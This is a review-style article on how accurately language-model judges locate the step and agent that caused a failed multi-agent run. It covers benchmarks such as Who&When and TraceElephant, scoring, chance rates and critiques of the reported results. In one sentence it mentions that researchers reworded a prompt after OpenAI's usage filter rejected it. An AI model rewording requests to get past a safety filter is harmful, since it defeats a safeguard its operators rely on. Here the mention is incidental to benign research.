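# How accurately language models locate the cause of failures in multi-step agent runs

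## What it means to locate the cause of a failed run

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a web browser, a command line or database access. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it gives an answer or reaches a round limit. The ordered record of the run is its *trajectory*. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step of a trajectory contains the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. An agent often needs more than 40 steps to resolve one reported issue in a software project.

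In a *multi-agent system*, several model-driven agents with different roles work on one task. One may plan, another browse the web, and another check the results. They usually take turns, so exactly one agent acts at each step and the whole run can still be recorded as a single numbered list.

A final pass/fail signal does not identify the faulty step, as Xu and Gao (2026) point out in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, so the developer may learn little more than that the run failed. A conventional program often throws an exception at the point of failure, but an agent can keep going after a mistake. Huo and colleagues warn that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have been based on it. Somebody therefore has to read the record, which is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts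 label 184 failed runs, which took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or roughly 27 minutes of expert time per run.

In *failure attribution*, a language model, called the *judge*, reads the record of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step that caused the failure. The developer then knows where to look, for example at one agent's instructions or at how the system passes work between agents.

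### Telling that, telling where, and repairing

Recognizing that a run failed (*detection*), finding where it went wrong (*localization*) and repairing it (*correction*) are different tasks. Detection alone can be hard. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study customer-service agents that stop before the task is done, raise no error and end with a polite message. Zhang and colleagues give the judge only failed runs, so it doesn't have to detect failure. Other designs combine detection and localization. In AFTraj, one of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao audit, the judge reads the run turn by turn and must state after each turn whether a failure has occurred yet. A wrong answer may mean that the judge reported a failure too early or that it never detected one.

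Correcting a fault takes more than locating it, because a developer who knows which step holds a wrong number still has to find the right one. A retry can also succeed without anyone locating the fault, because agents' outputs are partly random. Huo and colleagues note that the same test may fail on one attempt and pass on the next with no change to the system, so a successful retry is weak evidence that anyone found the fault. Some repair methods do depend on localization. Huo and colleagues describe one, AgentDebug, which restarts the agent from the blamed step with feedback about the error.

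### The counterfactual definition

To mark an answer right or wrong, a benchmark needs a rule for which step counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues supplied one along with their benchmark, Who&When. They treat a run τ as an alternating sequence of states and actions, in which exactly one agent acts at each time t. Z(τ) equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now take a step t at which agent i made a mistake. Replace its action with a correct one, leave all earlier steps alone, and let the later steps change in response. Call the altered run τ′. Then:

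Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

A mistake with Δ = 1 is *decisive*: correcting it turns failure into success. Several mistakes in one run may pass this test, so the definition gathers them in a set and takes the earliest:

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i, t) = 1}

cause = the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t

The definition is less precise than it looks, because the result depends on how the later steps change after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so correcting even a harmless slip would turn the failure into a success. The test separates causes from harmless slips only if the later agents react to the corrected step and otherwise behave as they would have anyway. Two continuations from the same corrected step can also end differently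 by chance, and the formula does not specify how many must succeed. In practice, experts labeled Who&When by reading the logs and judging which mistake was to blame, so the formula describes their aim rather than a calculation they carried out.

### One run, several causes

In an invented run, four agents must find the percentage by which a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The company's annual report gives revenue of 400 million for 2023 and 460 million for 2024, so the *reference answer*, the correct answer to the original task, is 15%.

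| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Splits the task: find both figures, compute the growth, check, answer |
| 2 | Reader | Opens the report and notes that the financial year ends in June. It ends in December, but nothing later depends on this |
| 3 | Reader | Copies the 2023 revenue correctly: 400 million |
| 4 | Reader | Copies the 2024 revenue as 640 million instead of 460 million |
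| 5 | Analyst | Computes the growth from 400 to 640 million: 60% |
| 6 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the figures with the report, but approves them without opening it |
| 7 | Planner | Looks for a second source, gets an error from the search tool and does not try again |
| 8 | Planner | Answers 60% |

If step 2's slip about June were corrected, the run would still fail because the Reader would misread the revenue at step 4, so step 2 is not decisive. Correcting step 4 would make the run succeed, because the Analyst would then arrive at 15%. The run would also succeed if the Checker opened the report at step 6 and sent the figure back. The Analyst's arithmetic at step 5 was sound, although arguably growth of 60% should have looked suspicious. Step 7 is also arguable, since a second search might have exposed the error. The rule is to take the earliest decisive error, and step 4 comes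 before steps 5, 6 and 7, so the answer is the Reader at step 4.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the cause as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and counts a mistake as recoverable as long as a later component has the explicit duty of catching it. In the paper's illustration, an agent makes up a fact, a verifier two steps later should notice but doesn't, and the verifier takes the blame. On the invented run, this definition would instead blame the Checker at step 6. The paper's formal version is stricter and requires that every feasible continuation from that point end in failure. Taken literally, it could move the cause to step 8, because the Planner could still have reopened the report after step 6, before answering. The rule about duties brings the cause back to step 6, because it counts only recoveries that the system's design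 provides for.

This reflects a disagreement about engineering. If occasional misread figures are inevitable, the fault lies in the Checker that does not check them. But repairing the Checker leaves a Reader that misreads tables, and the next misreading may occur in a part of the system that nobody checks. A developer would probably want to know about both steps, but a benchmark that allows one answer per run gives credit for only one of them.

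A simpler target is the first wrong step, whether or not it caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues contrast their task with ProcessBench, in which annotators marked the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. This target suits mathematics better than agent runs, because a later line of a derivation usually builds on the earlier ones, whereas an agent may write down a wrong fact and never use it. In the invented run, the first wrong step is the remark about June, which did not contribute to the failure. AFTraj's target is the first faulty turn, which also leaves open whether a harmless slip counts as a fault.

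In some failed runs, no step put the goal out of reach; the agent just stopped. For these, Naagarajan and Streif by convention label the point where the agent gave up, meaning the hand-off to a human or else the last use of a tool. They devised the convention for tasks that change a database, so it applies only loosely to the invented run, where it would put the label at the Planner's abandoned search in step 7.

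If a judge and an answer key define the cause of a failure differently, they will disagree even when the judge has read the run correctly. Naagarajan and Streif measured this with the open model Mistral-Small-24B as judge, on failed runs of an airline customer-service agent. The judge matched the key in 41% of runs under an ordinary prompt and in 85% when the prompt stated the give-up convention. On runs by a larger agent, the same change raised the match rate from 5% to only 31%, so the definition explains some of the error there but leaves most of it unexplained.

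### Scoring a guess

The *gold step* is the decisive step recorded in a benchmark's answer key. Suppose a judge reads the invented run and names the Reader at step 3: it has noticed that something is wrong with the revenue figures and picked the wrong figure. *Agent-level accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which the judge names the agent in the key. *Step-level accuracy* is the share in which it names exactly the gold step. A more lenient version accepts any answer within a set distance of the gold step, here one step. The marks depend on which definition produced the key:

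| Definition behind the key | Gold agent and step | Agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Reader, 4 | right | wrong | right |
| Missed duty to check | Checker, 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| First wrong step | Reader, 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Give-up point | Planner, 7 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Agent-level accuracy can credit a judge that names the right agent for the wrong reason. A judge that blamed the Reader for the slip about June would score a point under the earliest-decisive-error key, even though its explanation has nothing to do with the failure. Accepting steps within a set tolerance of the labelled one is easier to defend, since a developer whom the judge sends to step 3 will probably read step 4 as well. Zhang and colleagues argue that a range of steps is often enough in practice, but they left runs of at most ten steps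 out of this measure because a wide tolerance would inflate the scores.

The judge's task also depends on whether it sees the reference answer. If it is given the reference answer of 15%, it can work out that 15% growth on 400 million gives 460 million, and see that step 4 has 640 million instead. Without the reference answer, it has to find the discrepancy from the record alone, which it can do only if the record contains the relevant page of the report. Zhang and colleagues test judges under both conditions, and a score means little unless the reader knows which condition applies.

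### The chance rate

A judge that picks one of n steps at random has a 1/n chance of naming the gold step, which is 12.5% for the eight-step invented run. Accepting answers within one step of the gold step, step 4, triples that chance to 37.5%, because steps 3, 4 and 5 all count as right. In a 50-step run with the gold step in the middle, the same tolerance gives a random guess a 6% chance.

For a whole benchmark, the chance rate is the average of 1/n over its runs. This differs from one divided by the average length, because short runs raise it. Two runs of 5 and 50 steps have a chance rate of 11%, but one divided by their average length is under 4%. The difference can be large in real data. In one set of 34 failed airline runs, Naagarajan and Streif report an average of 5.5 steps and a chance rate of 50.2%. Fourteen of those runs have only one step, so any guess about them is right.

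An accuracy percentage therefore means little without the chance rate. A step-level accuracy of 30% is one and a half times the chance rate on runs of five steps and fifteen times the chance rate on runs of fifty. Agent-level accuracy also depends on chance, since a random choice among the four agents in the invented run is right a quarter of the time. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Gold steps are not spread evenly through runs, so a fixed rule that ignores the run's content, such as "always name the last step", can do far better.

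Published chance rates can be hard to reconstruct. For the shorter runs in Who&When, which come from automatically assembled teams of agents, Zhang and colleagues give a step-level chance rate of 19.06%. Naagarajan and Streif average 1/n over the same 126 runs, where n is the number of steps in a run, and get 12.0%. The lower figure fits the data better, because these runs have five to ten steps and average 8.7, while a rate of 19% would require nearly all of them to have only five or six. Zhang and colleagues report six step-level scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o on these runs, and four of the six fall between the two rates, so whether they beat chance depends on which rate is used.

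## The Who&When benchmark: human-labelled failure logs from 2025

Zhang and colleagues describe Who&When as the first benchmark for automated failure attribution, and researchers were still testing new methods on it in October 2026. Its 184 failed runs come from 127 agent systems. One system produced 58 of them, and the other 126 systems produced one each.

An algorithm called CaptainAgent built the 126 small systems, each for one question. It gives every agent a name, instructions and tools, and repeatedly revises the team to complete the task. Zhang and colleagues kept the final team and its run if the answer was still wrong. All these agents use GPT-4o, and their runs have at most ten steps.

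The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose team of five agents. Its Orchestrator makes the plan and instructs the others, which include a WebSurfer that operates a browser and a FileSurfer that reads local files. These runs are 5 to 130 steps long.

The questions come from two benchmarks for AI assistants, GAIA and AssistantBench. One question is in which year Apple's share price first went above $50, according to Google Finance and ignoring stock splits. Magentic-One took 129 steps, tried four plans and ran out of rounds.

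The two groups differ in team design as well as in length, so length alone may not explain a gap between their scores.

### How three experts labelled the runs

Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs in three rounds. In the first, each took a third of the runs, recorded the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and marked any labels they doubted. In the second, they discussed the doubtful labels until all three agreed. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and relabelled any that had problems.

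Experts spent about 22 minutes labelling a generated run and about 39 minutes labelling a Magentic-One run. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the site to check whether the information was there, which a judge that only reads the log cannot do.

Zhang and colleagues report that 15–30% of labels were doubtful, depending on the expert. Their detailed figures range from 17% to 26% and imply about 37 doubtful labels out of 184. When the experts voted on one another's doubtful labels, they initially disagreed in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on the pair, although each rate is based on only about a dozen labels. No comparable disagreement rate exists for the other four-fifths of the labels, because no two experts labelled the same run independently, and in the third round the checker started from a colleague's answer.

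The experts' guideline is also looser than the formula for a decisive error. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its main points. Experts choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then the first step at which that agent made a mistake. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they must still pick one. In the invented run about company revenue, the Reader made the most serious mistake, by misreading a figure at step 4. But its first mistake was the harmless slip about June at step 2, so the gold step is step 2 if the guideline is taken literally. An expert would probably use common sense and choose step 4, but a judge that has not been given the guideline cannot determine which rule the expert followed.

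Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions and considered 14 of them uncertain. In seven of the 14, they found no clear error at the gold step. In five of the other runs, the gold step is an error message from the model provider, sent because its content filter had blocked a request. The label is easy to defend because the run broke down at that step, but it is odd to hold an agent responsible for the error.

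### Three ways of questioning the judge

Zhang and colleagues put the question to the judge in three ways, which later work such as *StepFinder* (2026) still uses as baselines.

In the *all-at-once* procedure, the judge receives the task and the entire log, then names the agent and step responsible for the failure in a single answer. The log includes how the run turned out, but the judge has to find one step in all of it.

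In the *step-by-step* procedure, the judge receives the log one step at a time and decides whether each step contains a mistake. The procedure ends at the first "yes" and returns that step and its agent. The judge must therefore decide before seeing whether a mistake had any consequences. In the invented run, a careful judge would flag the slip about June at step 2 and never reach the misread revenue.

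The judge is also more likely to raise a false alarm before the gold step when that step comes later in the log. If it wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has an 81% chance of reaching a gold step at position 5, but only a 14% chance of reaching one at position 40.

In the *binary search* procedure, the judge sees the log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then sees only that half and decides again, until one step is left. The invented run takes three decisions: steps 1–4 or 5–8, then 1–2 or 3–4, then 3 or 4. A run of 128 steps takes seven. The judge can't correct a wrong choice, because the procedure never returns to a discarded half. If its errors are independent, a judge that chooses correctly four times out of five would find the step in 51% of eight-step runs and 21% of 128-step runs. The judge also loses context it may need, since after the first decision in the invented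 run it no longer sees the wrong final answer.

### What GPT-4o scored

The main experiments use GPT-4o as the judge, so on the generated runs it judges agents that also use GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of the judge's answers that were correct, both when it is given the reference answer and when it is not, beside the rates for random guessing that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Measure and procedure | Generated, with answer | Generated, without | Magentic-One, with answer | Magentic-One, without |
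|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: random | 29.10 | 29.10 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Agent: all-at-once | 54.33 | 51.12 | 55.17 | 53.44 |
| Agent: step-by-step | 35.20 | 26.02 | 34.48 | 32.75 |
| Agent: binary search | 44.13 | 30.11 | 51.72 | 36.21 |
| Step: random | 19.06 | 19.06 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Step: all-at-once | 12.50 | 13.53 | 5.26 | 3.51 |
| Step: step-by-step | 25.51 | 15.31 | 7.02 | 8.77 |
| Step: binary search | 23.98 | 16.59 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

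The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, but these figures come from different methods. The 53.5% is the mean of the four all-at-once scores for the agent, and the 14.2% is the mean of the four step-by-step scores for the step. All-at-once averages only 8.7% on the step, and step-by-step averages only 32.1% on the agent.

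The means also give the 58 Magentic-One runs as much total weight as the 126 generated ones. Averaging the two groups obscures a large difference between them. The step-by-step method finds the step that caused the failure in about 20% of the generated runs and about 8% of the Magentic-One runs.

Five of the twelve step scores are below the published random rates. One is the all-at-once score on Magentic-One runs without the reference answer. The other four are on generated runs: all-at-once with and without the answer, and step-by-step and binary search without it. These four are above the lower random rate that Naagarajan and Streif calculated.

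One score for naming the agent is also below chance, that of the step-by-step method on generated runs without the answer. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that every method beats random guessing at this task. Their 12% random rate for Magentic-One's agents also looks wrong, because a blind guess among five agents should be right 20% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an average of 5.7 agents in these runs, which would still make the random rate at least 17%. All the agent scores on Magentic-One runs are well above 20%.

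On Magentic-One runs, the best step score, 8.77%, represents only five correct answers out of 57, and the worst, 3.51%, represents two. All three procedures did poorly, but the 95% confidence interval for the best score is about 4% to 19%, so the scores are too imprecise to show which procedure is best on long runs.

The large gap in accuracy between naming the agent and naming the step is better established. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, GPT-4o, using the all-at-once procedure without a reference answer, names the right agent in 59.77% of Magentic-One runs and the right step in 6.90%. Individual scores are less stable. The same paper reports that the step-by-step procedure names the right agent in 49% of these runs, compared with 33% in the original paper.

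Providing the reference answer improves accuracy at identifying the responsible agent in all six comparisons, by as much as 15 points for binary search. It improves accuracy at identifying the step in only three of six, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helps every method on every measure. The clearest gain in step accuracy is on generated runs, where the step-by-step method rises from 15% to 26%. On Magentic-One runs, no step score changes by more than a single run. A possible reason is that one can often trace a wrong answer back to its source in a ten-step run, while many of the long runs never came near an answer.

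### Near misses

For the Magentic-One runs only, Zhang and colleagues also counted answers within one to five steps of the gold step. The table shows the percentages, averaged over the conditions with and without the reference answer. The last column gives an upper limit for a random guess. At most 2k + 1 steps lie within k steps of the gold step, so the chance that a random guess lands in that range is at most 2k + 1 times its 4.16% chance of an exact hit.

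| Tolerance | All-at-once | Step-by-step | Binary search | Random guess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.39 | 7.90 | 6.90 | 4.2 |
| ±1 | 12.07 | 14.66 | 13.79 | 12.5 |
| ±2 | 19.83 | 16.38 | 18.97 | 20.8 |
| ±3 | 30.17 | 18.10 | 22.41 | 29.1 |
| ±4 | 37.07 | 31.90 | 31.89 | 37.4 |
| ±5 | 43.10 | 33.62 | 36.21 | 45.8 |

All-at-once is the least accurate method when the exact step is required, but the most accurate from a tolerance of two steps onward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading the whole log becomes competitive once an approximate location is enough. But its scores follow the upper limit for random guessing almost exactly. The true chance rate is somewhat lower than this limit, because the window is cut off at the ends of a run and can cover the whole of a very short one. Random guessing would still produce much of the rise from 4% to 43%. A developer given a range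 of eleven steps has less to read, but may not have a better idea of where the fault is.

### Is long context to blame?

Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One runs by length into five bands, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130. All three procedures were less accurate on longer runs, and accuracy fell more steeply for naming the step than for naming the agent. In the longest band, all three almost never found the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to language models' difficulty in retrieving a specific piece of information from a long text. This would also explain why the all-at-once procedure was worst at naming the step, since its judge sees the most text at once.

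Some decline is unavoidable, because the chance rate falls from between 6% and 20% in the shortest band of runs to about 1% in the longest. The bands contain fewer than twelve runs on average. Even a judge ten times better than chance would find only about one gold step in the longest band, so a score near zero there is little evidence of why judges fail.

The step-by-step method also lost the most accuracy as runs grew longer. Accumulating false alarms explain this at least as well as having too much text in view. If too much text were the main problem, the all-at-once method should have lost the most.

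Ma and colleagues tested this more directly. They noticed that the original all-at-once prompt did not number the steps, so a judge that had found the mistake still had to count messages to report its position. GPT-4o often failed at this, naming a step beyond the end of the log in 13.8% of Magentic-One runs and 20.6% of generated runs. The generated runs have ten steps or fewer, so context length can hardly explain the errors there.

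Ma and colleagues then numbered each step, changed nothing else, and ran the judge three times with access to the reference answer. Its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 6% to 21% on Magentic-One runs and from 15% to 40% on generated runs. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent barely changed. They also added a reminder of the experts' guideline, which raised step accuracy to 24% on Magentic-One runs but lowered it to 35% on generated runs. Both of these differences are within the variation between repeats.

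Numbering the steps makes the log slightly longer, so a shorter context cannot explain the improvement. The test does not rule out a retrieval problem, because numbers may also help a model keep track of a long text. But it does undermine the comparison between procedures. In the step-by-step procedure, the program that feeds the log to the judge counts the steps, so the judge doesn't have to. This probably explains part of that procedure's apparent advantage. With numbered steps, the all-at-once procedure beats every step score in the original results, using a single call to the model.

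Even with numbered steps, GPT-4o scores 21% on the Magentic-One runs, about half its 40% on the generated ones. Relative to chance, however, it does better on the Magentic-One runs, scoring about five times the random rate, compared with two to three times for the generated runs, depending on whose random rate is used.

Long runs are also harder to label. Magentic-One often abandons a plan and makes a new one, and Ma and colleagues point out that each attempt may contain its own decisive error. They saw this in nine of the 14 runs with uncertain labels. In the run about Apple's share price, the benchmark labels step 4 as the decisive error, during the first of four plans, but they found no obvious error there. A judge that picks a step in the third plan gets no credit, even though it may handle long text well. GPT-4o matched the benchmark's label in 44% of the runs whose labels Ma and colleagues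 accepted and in 24% of those they doubted.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) sorts runs from five benchmarks by log file size and uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Accuracy falls as logs grow on the three benchmarks with the largest logs. Who&When shows no similar trend, but even the largest third of its logs has a median size of only 16 kilobytes. A newer model may also handle log lengths that GPT-4o could not, so these results don't establish what caused the errors in 2025.

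Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the gold step from a model's internal activations. On generated runs, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, named the right step at most 14% of the time when asked, while a probe on its activations found it 48% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has information about the failure that it does not express. That would count against the retrieval explanation, but the probes were trained on labelled runs and may have learned where in a run the gold step tends to be rather than anything about the mistake.

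The evidence suggests that long context was a smaller part of the problem than Zhang and colleagues thought, at least on these logs. Unnumbered steps explain much of the original failure, and ambiguous labels probably explain some of the rest.

### Combining procedures and using stronger models

All-at-once was better at naming the agent and step-by-step was better at naming the step, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. In their *hybrid* procedure, the judge first names an agent from the whole log, then goes step by step through only that agent's actions. On the Magentic-One runs, this raised step accuracy from 7.90% with step-by-step alone to 12.28%. If the judge names the wrong agent, it can no longer find the gold step, so step accuracy can't exceed the first pass's accuracy at naming the agent.

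The hybrid is expensive. The table gives the average cost per run in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Procedure | Tokens per run | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 17,106 | 4.39 |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 6.90 |
| Step-by-step | 87,720 | 7.90 |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 12.28 |

The hybrid uses nearly nine times as many tokens as all-at-once, and more than the two procedures use together (about 105,000), even though its second pass examines only one agent's actions. Ma and colleagues got a larger improvement by numbering the steps, which adds almost no tokens.

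Zhang and colleagues also tried two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, on the Magentic-One runs.

| Judge | All-at-once: agent | All-at-once: step | Step-by-step: agent | Step-by-step: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.31 | 4.39 | 33.62 | 7.90 |
| o1 | 41.38 | 10.34 | 36.21 | 13.79 |
| R1 | 56.90 | 3.45 | 32.76 | 6.90 |

R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on three of the four measures. The results for o1 are more encouraging than you would expect from the paper's summary. It found the step more often than GPT-4o under both procedures, though at best in only eight of 58 runs. It was clearly worse than GPT-4o at naming the agent from the whole log. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI's usage filter rejected the original prompt and Zhang and colleagues had to reword it for o1.

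On their project page, Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about long histories. Two reasoning models from around the start of 2025 are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and their scores are best treated as a starting point. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on newer models in 2026, the best step scores were 52% on generated runs and 39% on Magentic-One runs.

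### Totals over many runs

If a judge reads dozens of failed runs of the same system and most often attributes the failure to one agent, that agent may be the one to improve first, even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Magentic-One runs by counting how often each procedure attributed a failure to each agent. All three procedures attributed the most failures to the WebSurfer, as the experts had. Two of the three also agreed with the experts on the two agents most often at fault.

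They conclude that the procedures are more reliable for totals across many runs than for individual runs. This is plausible if the judge's errors are scattered and partly cancel out, but a judge with a consistent bias against one agent would give a misleading total however many runs it read. The test can't distinguish these cases, because a judge that blamed the WebSurfer every time, without reading anything, would also have identified the agent most often at fault. The comparison covers one system and counts only agents, so it provides no evidence that totals for steps are reliable.

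## Benchmarks with complete records and longer runs

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but mostly leave out the text it was responding to. For the invented run about company revenue, such a log would show that the Reader reported 640 million for 2024, but not the page of the annual report that gives 460 million. A judge could not tell whether the Reader misread the page or the page was wrong. Some of the low accuracy on Who&When may come from missing evidence rather than poor judgment.

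Chen and colleagues examined all 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them (about 39), a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the log. They work through one case, rerunning the original system to recover the missing inputs, but give no criterion for the count. Even if the figure is right, incomplete logs explain only part of GPT-4o's low original scores, because a judge that got every other run right would score 79%, far above them.

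### TraceElephant

To measure how the missing text affects accuracy, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with much fuller records. A program between the agents and their language model saves every request and reply, so each step includes the complete text the model received, what it wrote, and the raw results of any tool it called. Each run also comes with information about the system, such as the agents' roles, instructions and code, and an environment for rerunning the system.

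CaptainAgent produced 85 of the runs and Magentic-One 91, on questions from the same two sources as Who&When. The other 44 come from SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes reported bugs in software projects. For SWE-agent, agent-level accuracy means naming the right part of the system, such as the part that plans or the part that calls tools.

Three annotators labelled the runs. Before they discussed their labels, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the annotators, but alpha can be calculated only if at least some runs have more than one independent label. Following the rule about duties, the annotators blamed a later agent if it missed a mistake that it had the explicit job of catching. Who&When's experts had no such rule,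 so the two benchmarks may attribute the same kind of failure to different steps.

GPT-4o was again the main judge. Chen and colleagues tested the three procedures from Who&When and a fourth in which the judge works as an agent. It can list the outputs of all steps and open the full record of any step before it submits an answer. The table shows accuracy in percent when the judge has the reference answer or, for SWE-agent, the test results.

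| Procedure | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | SWE-agent: agent | SWE-agent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 64.7 | 29.4 | 58.2 | 25.2 | 63.6 | 29.6 |
| Step-by-step | 57.7 | 22.4 | 63.7 | 20.9 | 61.4 | 6.8 |
| Binary search | 25.9 | 14.1 | 38.5 | 13.2 | 52.3 | 11.4 |
| Judge as agent | 67.1 | 30.6 | 67.0 | 30.8 | 63.6 | 29.6 |
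| Judge as agent, with re-runs | 68.2 | 32.9 | 68.1 | 33.0 | 63.6 | 34.1 |

In all fifteen comparisons, step accuracy is 2 to 7 points lower without the reference answer. The effect is more consistent than in Who&When.

All-at-once is more accurate than step-by-step at finding the faulty step on all three systems, the reverse of the original Who&When result. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer runs overload the judge in the later rounds of the step-by-step procedure. This might explain the result for CaptainAgent, whose runs average 20.5 model calls in TraceElephant and 9.6 in Who&When, but it can't explain the result for Magentic-One, whose runs average 29.3 and 28.8 calls. The step numbers in TraceElephant's records are a more likely explanation, since Ma and colleagues found that numbering the steps was enough to make all-at-once the more accurate method.

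### What the fuller records add

Comparing the two benchmarks can't isolate the value of fuller records, because their runs and labels differ. Chen and colleagues therefore removed parts of TraceElephant's records and ran the judge again on the same runs, with the same labels.

| Record | All-at-once: agent | All-at-once: step | Judge as agent: agent | Judge as agent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
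| Full | 62 | 28 | 66 | 30 |
| Without system information | 55 | 21 | 57 | 23 |
| Without step inputs | 54 | 18 | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 51 | 16 | 54 | 17 |

When the judge works as an agent and sees only outputs, it finds the step that caused the failure in 17% of runs. With the full record it finds the step in 30%, a relative improvement of 76%, which is the figure Chen and colleagues highlight. The inputs matter slightly more than the system information, and both matter more for identifying the step than for identifying the agent responsible.

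This is good evidence that missing information lowers accuracy, although two details could inflate the effect. First, Chen and colleagues list the step number among a step's input fields, so removing the inputs may have forced the all-at-once judge to count steps again. That is probably not the main cause of the drop, because the judge working as an agent needs step numbers to open individual steps, so it presumably still had them, and its accuracy fell just as much. Second, a judge can apply the rule about duties only if it knows which agent had to check what. The system information includes the agents' roles, so it might help less under an answer key that ignores duties.

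Even with the complete record, the judge fails to identify the step that caused the failure in 70% of runs. The task remained difficult with other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, while two much smaller models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, did worse. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current judges.

### A small gain from running the system again

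In the condition with re-runs, the judge proposes up to three suspect steps and describes what the agent should have done at each. A program re-runs the system up to a suspect step, changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and lets it continue for three steps. The result supports the judge's hypothesis if those steps go as predicted and the original problem does not return.

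Average step accuracy rises from 30.3% to 33.3% with the reference answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% without it. Out of 220 runs, that is 73 correct answers instead of 67 with the reference answer, and 60 instead of 57 without it. Chen and colleagues describe their results as averages over three repetitions, but every score in the table above corresponds to a whole number of runs, which would rarely happen with such averages. They don't report how much scores varied between repetitions, so gains of six and three correct answers could be noise.

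The check is also weaker than the counterfactual definition because it does not require the corrected run to succeed. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many runs would have failed again for unrelated reasons and longer continuations add random variation. A correction can therefore pass by improving the next few steps, even if the run would still fail.

### TrajErrBench

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, a benchmark of mostly longer runs in two domains that Who&When does not cover. In 400 runs from τ²-Bench, which average 29.3 steps, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The other 86 runs come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, and average 119.7 steps. The gold step is the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, excluding mistakes that the agent later repaired.

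Three annotators labelled each run. Their agreement on the gold step was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Both figures probably overstate agreement, because the annotators saw suggestions from three language models before choosing, which may have drawn them to the same step. Qi and colleagues also dropped the 24 of 110 coding runs in which no two annotators agreed. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 runs, or about 52% if the dropped runs are included.

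Qi and colleagues tested seven models as plain judges, which read the failed run and name the step that caused the failure in a single answer. They told the judges that the run had failed but gave them no reference answer. The table shows the range of the judges' step accuracies on TrajErrBench, Who&When and AgentDebugBench, an earlier benchmark that includes online shopping (WebShop) and household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld). The last column shows results for TrajDebug, a method that Qi and colleagues propose.

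| Runs | Average steps | Plain judges (%) | TrajDebug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated | 8.7 | 28.6–46.8 | 48.4 |
| AgentDebugBench, GAIA | 28.7 | 20.4–34.7 | 38.8 |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29.3 | 41.5–52.5 | 52.8 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 51.6 | 12.1–27.6 | 22.4 |
| AgentDebugBench, WebShop | 51.8 | 14.0–32.0 | 26.0 |
| AgentDebugBench, ALFWorld | 60.0 | 9.0–19.0 | 26.0 |
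| TrajErrBench, coding | 119.7 | 7.0–17.4 | 24.4 |

The coding runs have the lowest scores, and their length is only one possible reason. Qi and colleagues cut off log text beyond a limit, so the plain judges couldn't find mistakes in the missing part. These judges also had no information about which software tests had failed.

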